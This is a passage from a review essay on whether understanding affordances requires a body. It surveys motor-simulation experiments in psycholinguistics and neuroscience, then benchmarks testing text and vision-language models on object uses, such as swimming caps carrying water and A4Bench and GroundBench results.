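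Experimenters can control for word association by changing a sentence's grammar, which alters its meaning but keeps the main words the same. Bergen and Wheeler found a compatibility effect for "Beverley is closing the drawer" but not for "Beverley closed the drawer". One would expect this from Narayanan's networks from the 1990s, where the first sentence puts the token in the middle of the action and the second puts it at the result. Bergen and other colleagues found signs that readers simulate upward movement for "The cork rocketed" but not for "The numbers rocketed". These are the most interesting results in this literature for a theory of how sentences work, but the drawer experiment relies on the same kind of effect that failed to replicate in 18 laboratories.

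In *Meta-Analysis of Motor Compatibility Effects in Embodied Language Research*, Winter, Kaup and colleagues, again including Kaschak, are conducting a broader check by collecting studies of all such effects. The collection includes experiments on whether people pinch with the fingertips or grasp with the whole hand. These experiments matter most for affordances because the right grip depends on the object as well as on the verb.

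### "Lick", "pick" and "kick"

With brain scans, researchers do not have to infer a simulation from a later hand movement. In a widely cited 2004 study, Olaf Hauk and colleagues had people read verbs such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words increased activity in or near the motor areas that control the tongue, the fingers and the feet respectively. Other teams have reported similar patterns, although Schütt and colleagues also cite a dissenting study. The idea extends to the senses. In another study, reading "cinnamon" or "garlic" activated the part of the cortex that handles smell more than reading "coat" did.

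There is reasonable evidence that some simulation occurs, at least for single words, but this evidence is much less specific than the Indexical Hypothesis requires. "Kick" may activate the brain's foot area whether the sentence is about a football or a wardrobe, even though only the football is sensible to kick.

The scans also don't rule out Mahon and Caramazza's 2008 objection that motor activity may only follow understanding. A hungry person may salivate when reading about a lemon, but nobody thinks that salivating is how people understand the word "lemon". If the foot area likewise responded only after a reader had understood "kick", the scans would look the same.

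According to *Demonstrating the causal role of the motor and the inhibitory neural networks*, recordings of the brain's electrical activity show motor areas responding about 200 milliseconds after an action word appears. Supporters of simulation consider this too early for the response to be a result of having already understood the word. But activity can spread through the brain quickly, and nobody knows exactly when a reader has understood a word, so the early response makes that explanation less plausible without ruling it out.

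If understanding action sentences depends on the motor system, damage to that system should impair understanding. Greco mentions a study in which people with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the control of movement, were slower than healthy people to understand sentences about actions. This result fits the weaker claim that simulation helps understanding, but it does not support the claim that people cannot understand action sentences without simulation. The disease can also slow people down in general, so a convincing study needs to show that it slows them more on action sentences than on equally difficult sentences about something else.

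### Interfering with the motor cortex

Magnetic stimulation lets researchers briefly disturb a small area of a healthy brain. A coil held against the scalp sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex below. A single pulse over the hand area makes the hand muscles twitch, and the size of the twitch indicates how ready the area was to act. Repeated pulses can disrupt the area for a while, so researchers can test whether people become worse at understanding the word "pick".

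In 2005 Giovanni Buccino and colleagues applied single magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of eight people as they listened to sentences about hand and foot actions. Sentences about hands reduced the twitch in hand muscles, and sentences about feet reduced it in foot muscles. In *Does listening to action-related sentences modulate the activity of the motor system?* (2015), Gianelli and Dalla Volta repeated the experiment with 21 people. Sentences about hands increased the twitch in hand muscles, and sentences about feet had no effect on foot muscles. Either result would show that language affects the motor system, but it is hard to build a theory on an effect that changes direction between studies.

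Supporters of the simulation theory have had some better results with repeated pulses. In two studies, disrupting the hand area slowed people's judgements about verbs for hand actions compared with other verbs. Kuipers and colleagues (2013) measured the N400, an electrical response that reflects how easily the brain fits a word into its context. Stimulation impaired this response for pairs of hand verbs but not for pairs of mouth verbs. In a 2008 study by Barbara Tomasino and colleagues, however, stimulating the motor cortex affected how people dealt with action verbs when they had to imagine the actions, but not when they read silently or judged how common the words were. This result would be expected if people can simulate an action when asked but do not need to do so to read.

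In *Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension stand on solid ground?*, Solana and Santiago (2022) looked at 43 studies that had used magnetic pulses or weak electric currents. Forty of them had concluded in favour of simulation. To test how trustworthy this evidence was, they used a p-curve, which examines only the significant results. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. In that case, a p-value between 0 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.04 and 0.05, whereas a real effect should make very small values much more common.

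The 32 p-values that Solana and Santiago could use were skewed towards the small end, as they would be if the effects were real. But the skew was no longer convincing once they removed the single most extreme value. The curve was also not flat enough to show that the effects were absent, so the evidence was still inconclusive after almost two decades of work.

Solana and Santiago also estimated the studies' power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists, at 29%. Yet about 70% of the key tests were significant, which suggests that unfavourable results went unreported. In *Worse than expected* (2023), they reanalysed the studies with a method that handles differences between experiments better, and estimated that only about a fifth of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repetition. The analysis also implied six to ten unreported results for every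 significant one. Solana and Santiago doubt that hundreds of finished studies went unpublished. They think it more likely that researchers tried several analyses and reported those that gave significant results. The studies had 23 participants on average, and only one of the 43 had registered a plan in advance.

None of this proves that the effects are false. An average power of 30% could mean that every study tested a real effect and had a 30% chance of detecting it. It could also mean that half of the studies had a 55% chance of detecting a real effect and the other half tested effects that don't exist, with the usual 5% chance of a false positive, since (55 + 5) / 2 = 30.

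Solana and Santiago then ran a better experiment of their own, with Daniel Casasanto and others. *No support for a causal role of primary motor cortex* (Solana, Escámez and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered study that used stimulation to disrupt the primary motor cortex, the area that sends signals most directly to the muscles. People then read phrases such as "turning off the light" and chose between a concrete interpretation ("flipping a switch") and a more abstract one ("going to sleep"). If motor activity helps to build the meaning, disrupting it should make people choose the concrete interpretation less often. But the data were more than 30 times as probable if stimulation had no effect as if it had one, and further checks suggested that the stimulation had worked. This is strong evidence against a role for the primary motor cortex in that choice. It is weaker evidence about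 areas that plan movements, and people may still need motor knowledge to judge whether an unusual action would succeed.

### An experiment that could decide

Mahon and Caramazza's objection will not yield to further demonstrations that motor areas light up. The experiments that could settle it interfere with those areas and then measure understanding, and they need some safeguards that many earlier ones lacked:

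- Participants should not answer with the part of the body whose brain area the researchers have disturbed. Otherwise a slow answer may only mean a slow hand.
- Disturbing the hand area should impair "pick" more than "kick", and disturbing the foot area should do the reverse. A general loss of concentration would not produce that pattern.
- The test should include what people understood, and not only how fast they answered.
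- The plan should be public in advance, with enough participants to detect a small effect.

Such an experiment would show whether the motor system helps people understand action words. To learn whether it supplies affordances, researchers would need materials more like Glenberg and Robertson's, in which Marissa makes the same movements whether she stuffs her sweater with leaves or clothes, and nearly the same movements when she tries water. If the motor system works out what objects allow, disrupting it should make readers worse at judging which filling would make a good pillow, though they should still be able to say who filled what with what. If readers instead rely on general knowledge that water leaks through sweaters, the disruption should not affect their judgments. Detecting an effect as small as d = 0.14 would take about 400 people, each of whom would need a session of magnetic brain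 stimulation.

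## Tests of models trained on text

Language models now learn from thousands of times as much text as LSA, the model that Glenberg and Robertson tested, and they also use word order. They are therefore a much fairer test of how much can be learned about affordances from text.

### What people leave out

Some knowledge is hard to learn from text because people have less reason to write down what they can easily work out. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) illustrates this with the size of a house. Nobody writes that they can walk around inside their house and that it must therefore be bigger than they are. Researchers call this reporting bias, and it means that how often a fact appears in text is a poor guide to how common it is in the world.

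Reporting bias affects ordinary affordances because they are too obvious to mention, whereas unusual ones are missing from text because they hardly ever come up. Jones and colleagues give the example of using a warm thermos to press the wrinkles out of a skirt. A model's training text probably contains no sentence about this, and the model could infer it only if people write about thermoses and irons in sufficiently similar ways.

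Text reflects obvious facts even when it doesn't state them. For example, the complaint that a trophy is too big for a suitcase makes sense only if a thing must be smaller than its container. A model that has learned this rule will predict such sentences better.

Loureiro and Jorge (2018), in *Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling*, tried to extract affordances from what people do write. They took about a billion words of Wikipedia and used a program that labels who did what to whom. In "John drinks red wine slowly", for example, John is the drinker and the wine is the thing drunk. They then built a table with a row for each word and a column for each role, and scored how much more often each word filled a role than chance would predict:

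PMI(w, r) = log [ n(w, r) × N / (n(w) × n(r)) ]

Here n(w, r) is how often word w fills role r, n(w) and n(r) are the total counts of w and r, and N is the number of observations. Suppose "wine" occurs 1,000 times in a million observations and the role "thing drunk" occurs 2,000 times. They would be expected to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 200 times, the score is log(200/2), or log 100. Loureiro and Jorge set negative scores to zero and filled gaps in the table with values from words used in similar ways.

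To imitate Glenberg's meshing, Loureiro and Jorge's program takes two words and looks for verbs that suit the first as the doer and the second as the thing affected. For "man" and "cup" it finds "drink", "pour" and "spill". For "newspaper" and "face" it finds "cover", "expose" and "poke". "Cover" is the answer Glenberg and Robertson wanted, but in Wikipedia, newspapers that cover or expose something are usually reporting a story or a scandal. The program cannot separate these senses, so it may well have found "cover" through the reporting sense. Loureiro and Jorge tested their word vectors on how similar words are, but did not test whether the extracted actions are possible.

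### From actions to properties

Forbes and colleagues tested whether models from 2018, including Google's BERT, could judge which objects, actions and properties go together. Annotators looked at 1,024 objects in photographs, picked the most common things people do with each object, and marked which of 50 properties it had. The models received only words and were trained on some examples before the test. They were scored with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a model misses correct pairs or accepts wrong ones.

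BERT scored 0.88 at matching objects with actions, such as boots with lacing up, while a human expert scored 0.80. Outscoring the expert is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that ignored the object and gave the most common answer for each action also did so, with a score of 0.82.

The models did much worse at matching actions with properties, such as knowing that something people can plug in uses electricity, or that something that shatters is rigid. When Forbes and colleagues calculated a score for each action and averaged the scores, BERT got 0.36 and the expert 0.65. They concluded that such models learn only associations that people have explicitly written down. But the gap was much smaller with all the decisions pooled, where BERT scored 0.37 and the expert 0.40. The expert also judged only 50 examples.

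Forbes and colleagues also defined affordances as the actions people take with an object, which in practice meant the usual ones. A model can learn that people lace up boots from the many sentences that mention it, but Glenberg and Robertson's participants had to judge uses they had probably never encountered.

### Shirts, glasses and surprisal

Jones and colleagues went back to Glenberg and Robertson's 18 scenarios with three language models. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. The researchers measured how unexpected each object was to the model by its surprisal:

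surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model has learned that shirts can dry feet and glasses cannot, "glasses" should have the higher surprisal.

BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, each had about 340 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion and was trained on far more text. Only GPT-3's surprisal was reliably higher for nonafforded objects than for afforded ones. RoBERTa's surprisal distinguished the towel from the shirt but not the shirt from the glasses, so it reflected what people usually dry themselves with more than what they could use. GPT-3's surprisal distinguished the shirt from the glasses but not the towel from the shirt.

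Jones and colleagues then compared the models with 123 readers who had rated how sensible the sentences were. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variance in the ratings, while the label "afforded" or "nonafforded" explained 34%. Adding this label to GPT-3's surprisal improved the predictions of the ratings, so the readers were responding to something that the surprisal did not capture.

Glenberg thought the difference was that people have bodies, according to *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), the report of a workshop where he and Jones presented the work. He proposed that people simulate the scene and that language models struggle because they have only distributional information. The published paper is more cautious. It notes that the models may also have lacked innate knowledge of concepts, an ability to reason deliberately, or somewhere to store intermediate results.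 The models might also have been too small, since the one that did best was about 500 times the size of the others. The experiment compared people with three models that differed from them in all these ways at once, so it could not show which difference mattered.

Surprisal is also an awkward measure of what is possible because it depends on what people are likely to write, and people seldom write about drying their feet with a shirt, although it works. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), which tested models including Google's Gemma 2 (2024), found that their predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. Asking a model a question might therefore work better, but the wording matters. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023), which concerned human-made objects, the correlation between GPT-3's answers and people's was 0.81 with one way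 of presenting the scenarios and between 0.28 and 0.5 with five others.

### Wigs and swimming caps

The 18 scenarios have been in print since 2000, so newer models may have learned from articles that discuss them. To avoid this, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new problems for *Reasoning about Affordances*. In each, people or models had to replace a missing tool with one of four objects. For example, to carry water without a glass, they could choose a plate, a fork, a swimming cap or something irrelevant. The swimming cap is the right answer. The plate and the fork were included to mislead anyone who relies on association, because they are associated with glasses but do not carry water well.

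In their second experiment, 296 people took part, split among several versions of the task. One version had nine objects to choose from instead of four. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Four objects | Nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, told to assess each object first | 86 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to assess each object first | 81 | not tested |
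| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47 | 35 |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time with four objects and 11% with nine. GPT-3.5 rejected the swimming cap because its purpose is to keep water out. GPT-4o answered that someone could turn the cap upside down and use it as a container. When the missing tool was a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig. GPT-4o always chose it when told to assess each object first, and compared its strands to bristles. In a similar, earlier study by Eunice Yiu and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 scored 76%, children 85% and adults 96%.

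In the first experiment, GPT-4o got about 74% right with the ordinary instructions, which allowed it to name only its choice. When told to assess each object first, it got 85%, less than a percentage point below people. The model had no bodily experience in either case. The improvement therefore fits the suggestion that earlier models lacked deliberate reasoning, and makes it less likely that they did worse because they lacked bodily experience.

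The results were different for one problem, which was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. 80% of people chose a ruler, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually rejected the ruler as too blunt and chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may take physical experience to know that a thin, hard edge will go through soft food even if it isn't sharp. That is plausible, but the evidence is one problem out of 20, and newer models may well solve it.

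GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were also trained on images, so their success does not prove that text is enough. Claude 3.5 did much worse when pictures replaced the names of the objects, which at least suggests that it had not solved the problems by picturing the objects.

### Hiding the object's name

A model asked about a wig might recall that wigs are made of hair and reason from that. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this help by hiding the object's identity throughout a game of twenty questions. The model is given eight affordances, one of which is the right answer for the hidden object, and asks yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. A second program that knows the object answers them.

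The researchers measured how much each question narrowed the choice. If b(a) is the probability of affordance a after a question and b′(a) its probability before, the information gained is

Σ b(a) × log₂ [b(a) / b′(a)]

Suppose all eight affordances are equally likely and the answer to a question rules out four of them. The probability of each remaining affordance rises from 1/8 to 1/4, so the information gain is 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Three such questions would identify the correct affordance. Real properties do not divide affordances so neatly, and a method that always chose the question with the highest expected information gain succeeded in only 51% of games.

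The best of 15 language models succeeded in 45.9% of the 1,009 games, about 20 percentage points below the people who played a sample of the games. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 (2024) to DeepSeek-V4 (2026) and included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025). As games went on, the models tended to ask questions that ruled out very little.

The gap is striking because GPT-4o had nearly matched people at choosing swimming caps and wigs. It resembles BERT's trouble with actions and properties, since the player has to know which properties make an action possible. But the game also tests planning. A player may know that a thin, rigid edge can cut and still waste questions on colour or size. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that missing knowledge was part of the problem. They gave some models written rules about the materials and shapes that each affordance requires, and this raised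 the success of openly available models by up to 15.2 points. Another language model had written the rules using databases of common knowledge, so the improvement came from more text.

### Rating words for the senses and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of about 4,400 words from four 2023 models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro) with ratings that thousands of people had given in earlier studies. Some questions concerned emotion, size or how easily people can imagine a thing. Others concerned the senses, or actions with the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso. The original wording produced replies that the model had no body, so the researchers asked instead how strongly "human beings" experience each word.

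On average, the models' ratings were closest to people's for questions that did not concern the senses or the body, less close for questions about the senses and least close for questions about actions. To allow for disagreement among people, Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people at least as well as they agreed with one another. It did in 16 of 28 comparisons for the first kind of question, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions.

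GPT-4 achieved both successes for actions. One was for the hand and arm, which matter most for the affordances of everyday objects. GPT-4's hand and arm ratings agreed with individual people's ratings better than people's ratings agreed with each other. The poor average for actions is therefore due in large part to weaker models and other parts of the body. A later model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4.

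Xu and colleagues suggest that models may have difficulty with actions because people describe movements less often than sights or feelings, which is reporting bias again, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, add that language may already contain a lot of sensory experience, which makes the two sources hard to separate. GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images, and some models may have been trained on the published ratings. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid these problems by predicting such ratings from simple word vectors learned only from text.

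In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to correct models' ratings by training GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on human ratings of 2,358 words on 11 dimensions. They then tested it on 1,572 other words, comparing the distances between words in its ratings with the distances in people's ratings. If people's ratings place "shout" close to "sing" and far from "table", the model's should do the same. The correlation between the two sets of distances rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after training.

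Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's ratings of English words, raising the figure to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them improved the model's ratings of actions too. However, training on multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge hardly improved the ratings of individual words.

A model could hardly learn from ratings of 2,358 words how people experience 1,572 other words unless it already had much of the relevant information. It probably learned from the training how to use this information to rate words, which would explain why practice on multiple-choice questions helped so little. But the ratings came from people with bodies, so the result does not show that a model can reach this level without any bodily experience, even second-hand.

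These studies test affordances only indirectly. People handle both shirts and glasses, so a model could rate the two words perfectly for hand actions and still fail to identify which object could dry a foot.

### Rating and listing

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models in two ways. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than the ones Xu and colleagues studied. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, touch, emotion and movement. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave ratings that had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The estimated ceiling, which is the correlation expected between two groups of people, was 0.87.

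In the other task, which was open-ended, the models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". A program sorted the answers into four kinds: sensing and acting, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. The researchers compared how often each kind came up for each word in the models' answers and in people's. No model correlated with people above about 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.97. The models produced more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and their answers resembled one another's more than they resembled people's.

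Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover this kind of knowledge when a question names the dimension, but do not use it as people do when answering freely. They also found that two Gemma 3 models held at least some of the information, because patterns of activity inside the models tracked human ratings for most dimensions, often with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8.

A second set of words included 119 concrete nouns, which are relevant because affordances mostly concern concrete things. The models' correlations with people there ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, against a ceiling of 0.92. Even the highest correlation was far below the ceiling, although Chlapanis and colleagues regard the gap as specific to abstract concepts.

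The difference between models' lists and people's may not reflect a difference in understanding. The task measures what someone chooses to mention, and a person who lists "nail" for "hammer" may still know that hammers are heavy. Developers also train chatbots to answer in a particular style. Versions of the models without this later training gave lists somewhat more like people's, so the style seems to explain part of the difference.

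The rating task gives a clearer picture of what size can do. Here are the correlations for two families of models that take only text, with parameters in billions:

| Model | Parameters | The senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

The larger models did far better on the senses but slightly worse on movement. Some of the newest models also did badly on movement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12. This is the best evidence in these studies that larger models don't do better on everything, although movement was only one of 14 questions, and a poorly understood question could produce the same result.

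### Is text enough, or do models take another route?

One reading of these results is that text contains enough information about affordances, but early models were too small to extract it. BERT failed on Erik's shirt and glasses, GPT-3 partly succeeded, and GPT-4o came close to human performance on harder problems that its developers could not have included in its training. Reporting bias evidently makes this knowledge harder to extract from text but does not remove it. Glenberg and Robertson's claim that no system of arbitrary symbols could make such distinctions now looks wrong, unless they would say that the number patterns inside a language model are not arbitrary symbols.

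Another reading is that models reach the same answers differently, for example by recalling facts about named objects and reasoning from them in words. This fits well with their poor results when the name is hidden and with their unusual lists of properties. The two readings are compatible, since one is about what text contains and the other is about how a model uses it. For example, a student can learn from a book that a ruler will cut a cucumber without ever having cut one.

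People also seem to solve these problems in different ways. When Gjerde and colleagues asked their first 100 participants how they had solved them, 65% said they had visualised the problems, 23% that they had reasoned about the objects' properties and 12% that they had relied on intuition. People's reports about their own thinking are not very reliable, but if almost a quarter of the participants did reason from properties, a model that does so is using a method that some people use too. A model's correct answers show that simulation with a body isn't necessary to produce them, but not that people answer without simulation.

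*Symbols and grounding in large language models* recommends comparing models with and without grounding. If they represent concepts in the same way, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand, and if they differ, data from people can show which is the better model of the mind. Results so far are mixed. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on dimensions related to vision, as one would expect if images had helped. But in the ratings of Chlapanis and colleagues, the text-only Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters reached 0.81 on the senses, while a version of the same size that also takes images reached 0.30. These pairs of models differ in more than their exposure to images, and images are only part of what a body provides.

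## Tests of affordance recognition from images

Most tests have found that vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are far worse than people at recognising affordances, even though images can supply information that text leaves out. For example, a picture of a matchbook next to a face shows that the matchbook is too small to shield the face, whether or not anyone has ever written so. A model may fail to perceive the object accurately, find the part that matters, work out how to use that part, or account for the body that has to use it.

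### What a photograph leaves out

Affordances depend on a body that is usually outside the picture. For example, a photograph of a jar on a high shelf doesn't show the height of the person who wants it.

Affordances also depend on properties that are not visible. A locked door looks like an unlocked one, and a suitcase full of books looks like an empty one. Even the way a part moves may not be visible. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (Sattigeri, 2026) left knobs out of a test because a single still picture does not show what to do with them.

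How people grasp an object also depends on their goal. Someone who wants to drink from a mug of hot coffee takes it by the handle, but someone passing it to a friend leaves the handle free. Using Gibson's postbox to mail a letter depends on custom, and a photograph shows the slot but not the postal service.

Answers are hard to mark because nobody could list everything an object affords. A brick, for example, can hold a door open or crack a nut, among many other uses. A model may therefore name a real affordance and lose a mark because it isn't in the answer key.

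Photographs also show few failed actions. People photograph their friends sitting on benches, but hardly ever someone trying to sit on a floor lamp. A model trained without such images can't use their absence to distinguish an impossible action from an unusual one. This problem is the visual counterpart of reporting bias in text, and it is one reason to have machines try actions directly.

Gibson thought that light carries enough information for people to perceive basic affordances, but he had in mind an animal that moves its head and walks around things, and a photograph has only one viewpoint. Models may also make poor use of the view they have. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on tasks that require more than one look at a picture, such as counting connected shapes. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (11%), while three people averaged 96%.

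### Ways of setting the task

One way to test a model is to have it label regions of an image. The UMD Part Affordance dataset, which Austin Myers and colleagues published in 2015, has pictures of about 105 tools with their parts labeled, such as a hammer's handle marked as something to grasp. The labels are the same for every user and in practice fit an adult human hand. They also leave out how hard to grip and which way to move.

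A robot needs something more definite to aim at, so other tests have the model choose a point of contact. These tests still don't cover what the robot should do once it reaches that point. *Embodied3DBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and reports that grasp points and paths of movement were much harder for them to work out than the static layout of a scene.

In a third kind of test, the model names an action. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) uses eight labels, such as "openable" and "stackable". GPT-5.4 was right 81% of the time, and a model trained on other images from the same collection was right 98% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best on "rollable" (95%) and worst on "movable" (62%). That makes sense, because an image shows an object's roundness but not its weight. But the label "movable" doesn't specify who moves the object, so a model could learn to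 match the annotators' labels without learning anything about bodies.

A question in ordinary language can mention the body, the goal and the local customs, so it can cover nearly everything that the other formats omit. But the result depends heavily on how people write the questions and mark the answers.

### A4Bench and its compass

The best-known set of such questions is A4Bench, introduced by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is a language model that also takes images.) Sixty annotators developed its 2,000 questions, of which 1,282 concern what can be done with things because of their shape, size or material. The other 718 concern affordances that are misleading or that vary. For example, a pillow may look like a fire hydrant, fresh concrete can be walked on only after it has cured, and a stroller is a seat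 for an infant but not for an adult.

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models. Nine were commercial, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and eight were openly available, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Gemini 2.0 Pro did best overall, getting 18.05% of the questions exactly right. People got between 81.25% and 85.34%, and random guessing got 5.55%.

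| Questions about | Best model (%) | People (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed properties of things | 14.9 | 82–86 | 1.8 |
| Misleading looks | 69.5 | 84–87 | 44.9 |
| Change over time | 13.3 | 81–84 | 1.4 |
| Culture | 24.6 | 79–85 | 0.9 |
| Differences between individuals | 12.3 | 76–82 | 0.05 |

The marking explains a good deal of these very low scores. One question shows a compass and offers five descriptions. Three are correct: a compass is a tool for finding directions, is useful in the wilderness, and works by the Earth's magnetic field. The other two, that it measures time and that it draws circles, are false. The model has to pick every correct description without knowing how many there are. If it picks only the one about directions, it scores zero, even though that description is correct.

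Models seem to have often chosen too few options. When Gemini 2.0 Pro picked an option, it was right 68% of the time, but it picked only 39% of the correct options. Random guessing found 58% of them because it picked more options. Judged option by option, Gemini was right about 60% of the time and people were right at least 90% of the time. Part of that gap may have come from models tending to choose only one answer.

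The annotators had also revised questions until a model got them wrong, which lowers models' scores but not people's. It is also doubtful whether "operates using Earth's magnetic field" describes an affordance. The 18% is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would misjudge an ordinary object.

The questions about individuals are the closest to Gibson's definition, and 15 of the 17 models scored lowest on them. This fits the idea that models don't account for the agent's body. However, random guessing also scored lowest on these questions, so they probably had more options or more correct answers than the rest.

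### Picking up the camera

A4Bench shows that models fail, but not at which step. In the test without knobs, Sattigeri tried to separate finding the part to act on from knowing what to do with it. Sattigeri reports that in an earlier benchmark, ManipBench, 33 model versions averaged about 40% on objects with moving parts, while people scored about 99%.

The test used computer-generated pictures of 19 such objects, including safes, cameras, remote controls and refrigerators. The correct action was "pull" for ten of them, "push" for eight and "lift" for one. Eight models took part: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and the small, openly available Qwen3-VL-8B. Each model saw every object under three prompts:

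| Prompt | Share of actions correct | Correct answers of "push" |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the part and picks from five actions | 0.158–0.474 | 1 of 64 |
| The prompt names the part; the model picks from five actions | 0.684–0.947 | 63 of 64 |
| The prompt names the part; the model answers in its own words | not scored | 60 of 64 in pressing language |

With the first prompt, every model scored below 0.526, the score a program would get by always answering "pull". With the second, all eight models scored above 0.526, and GPT-5 went from 9 correct answers to 18.

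The models answered "push" only once in 64 tries, and their written answers show why. Asked what a robot should do with a camera, they explained how to pick it up, while the marking scheme expected them to press its button. They clearly knew that people press buttons, since each model described pressing for six to eight of the eight "push" objects when the prompt named the part and let it answer in its own words. Sattigeri concludes that the main obstacle is part grounding, or finding the part of the pictured object that the action should be performed on.

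I think this reading is only half right. A model that picks up a camera has not failed to find the button. The first prompt gave no goal, so picking up the camera is as good an answer as pressing the button.

A second task gives more direct evidence: the models marked where to grasp an object. On 28 photographs of tools, a program that always pointed to the centre of the image missed the right spot by an average of 0.097, scaled to image size. Only Claude Fable 5 (0.023), Qwen3-VL-8B (0.036) and GPT-5 (0.063) clearly did better. Claude Opus 5 was about as good as the program, and the other four models were worse. On the 19 computer-generated pictures, no model did better than the program.

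These results looked much better at first, when Sattigeri counted any point within 15% of the image's diagonal from the target as a hit and four models scored 100%. But the tools were all near the middle of their photographs, so the program that always pointed at the centre scored 93%. An early marking rule was also wrong for 4 of the 19 objects, including a keyboard key, for which it listed pulling as the correct action.

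Nineteen objects is a very small sample. Each object is worth more than five percentage points, and a model that gets 15 right could have a true accuracy from about 57% to 91%. The rise is too large and too regular to be luck, but the ranking of the models means little. All eight models were tested on the same objects, so their agreement doesn't show that the result would hold for other objects. Every "push" object had a button, and the test's three correct actions cover very little of what people do with their hands.

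### A place without a name

Naming the part may help a model find it, but may also give away the answer, since anyone who reads "button" can guess "push" with their eyes shut. Sattigeri (2026), in *GroundBench*, tested this by supplying the part's name and its location separately. Three OpenAI models saw the same 19 objects and chose from eleven actions. These are the shares they got right:

| Supplied with the picture | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
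|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Object's name | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Object's name, part's location | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Object's name, part's name | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Object's name, part's location and name | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| All of these, and how the part moves | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Always answering "pull" would again score 0.53. The first two rows are again an unfair test of the models, because the prompt did not indicate which part of the object the marking scheme referred to. A washing machine, for example, has a door to pull and buttons to press.

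The third row is surprising. The prompt gave the part's coordinates, and the models repeated them almost perfectly, yet none did better than the constant answer. The location did not help them enough to identify the part or what to do with it. They did well once they had its name.

The models may not have needed the picture. When Sattigeri removed it and left the part's name, GPT-5's score rose from 13 to 17 out of 19. But GPT-4o mini, given both the name and the location, fell from 16 to 9 without the picture. The large improvement in the earlier study may therefore come largely from an association between words, which a model can learn from text, but that doesn't explain everything.

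The third row should also be read with some caution, because the box around the part was only approximate for 12 of the 19 objects. The models also received the location as four numbers, and a model might recognise a button but have trouble matching those numbers to a patch of the picture. Drawing the box on the image would help check this. The results also vary with the wording. GPT-5 scored 0.947 in the first study and 0.68 here, although both studies used the same objects and gave the part's name.

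In another GroundBench test, the prompt names a different part of the object from the usual one. A model that merely associates each object with one action should still give the usual action. Across 74 such requests, GPT-5 gave the action for the newly named part 86% of the time and the old action 7% of the time. But it failed all nine requests where the correct answer changed from "push" to "lift". It hardly ever answered "lift" anywhere in the benchmark, so these failures may be specific to that word.

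### Bodies unlike ours

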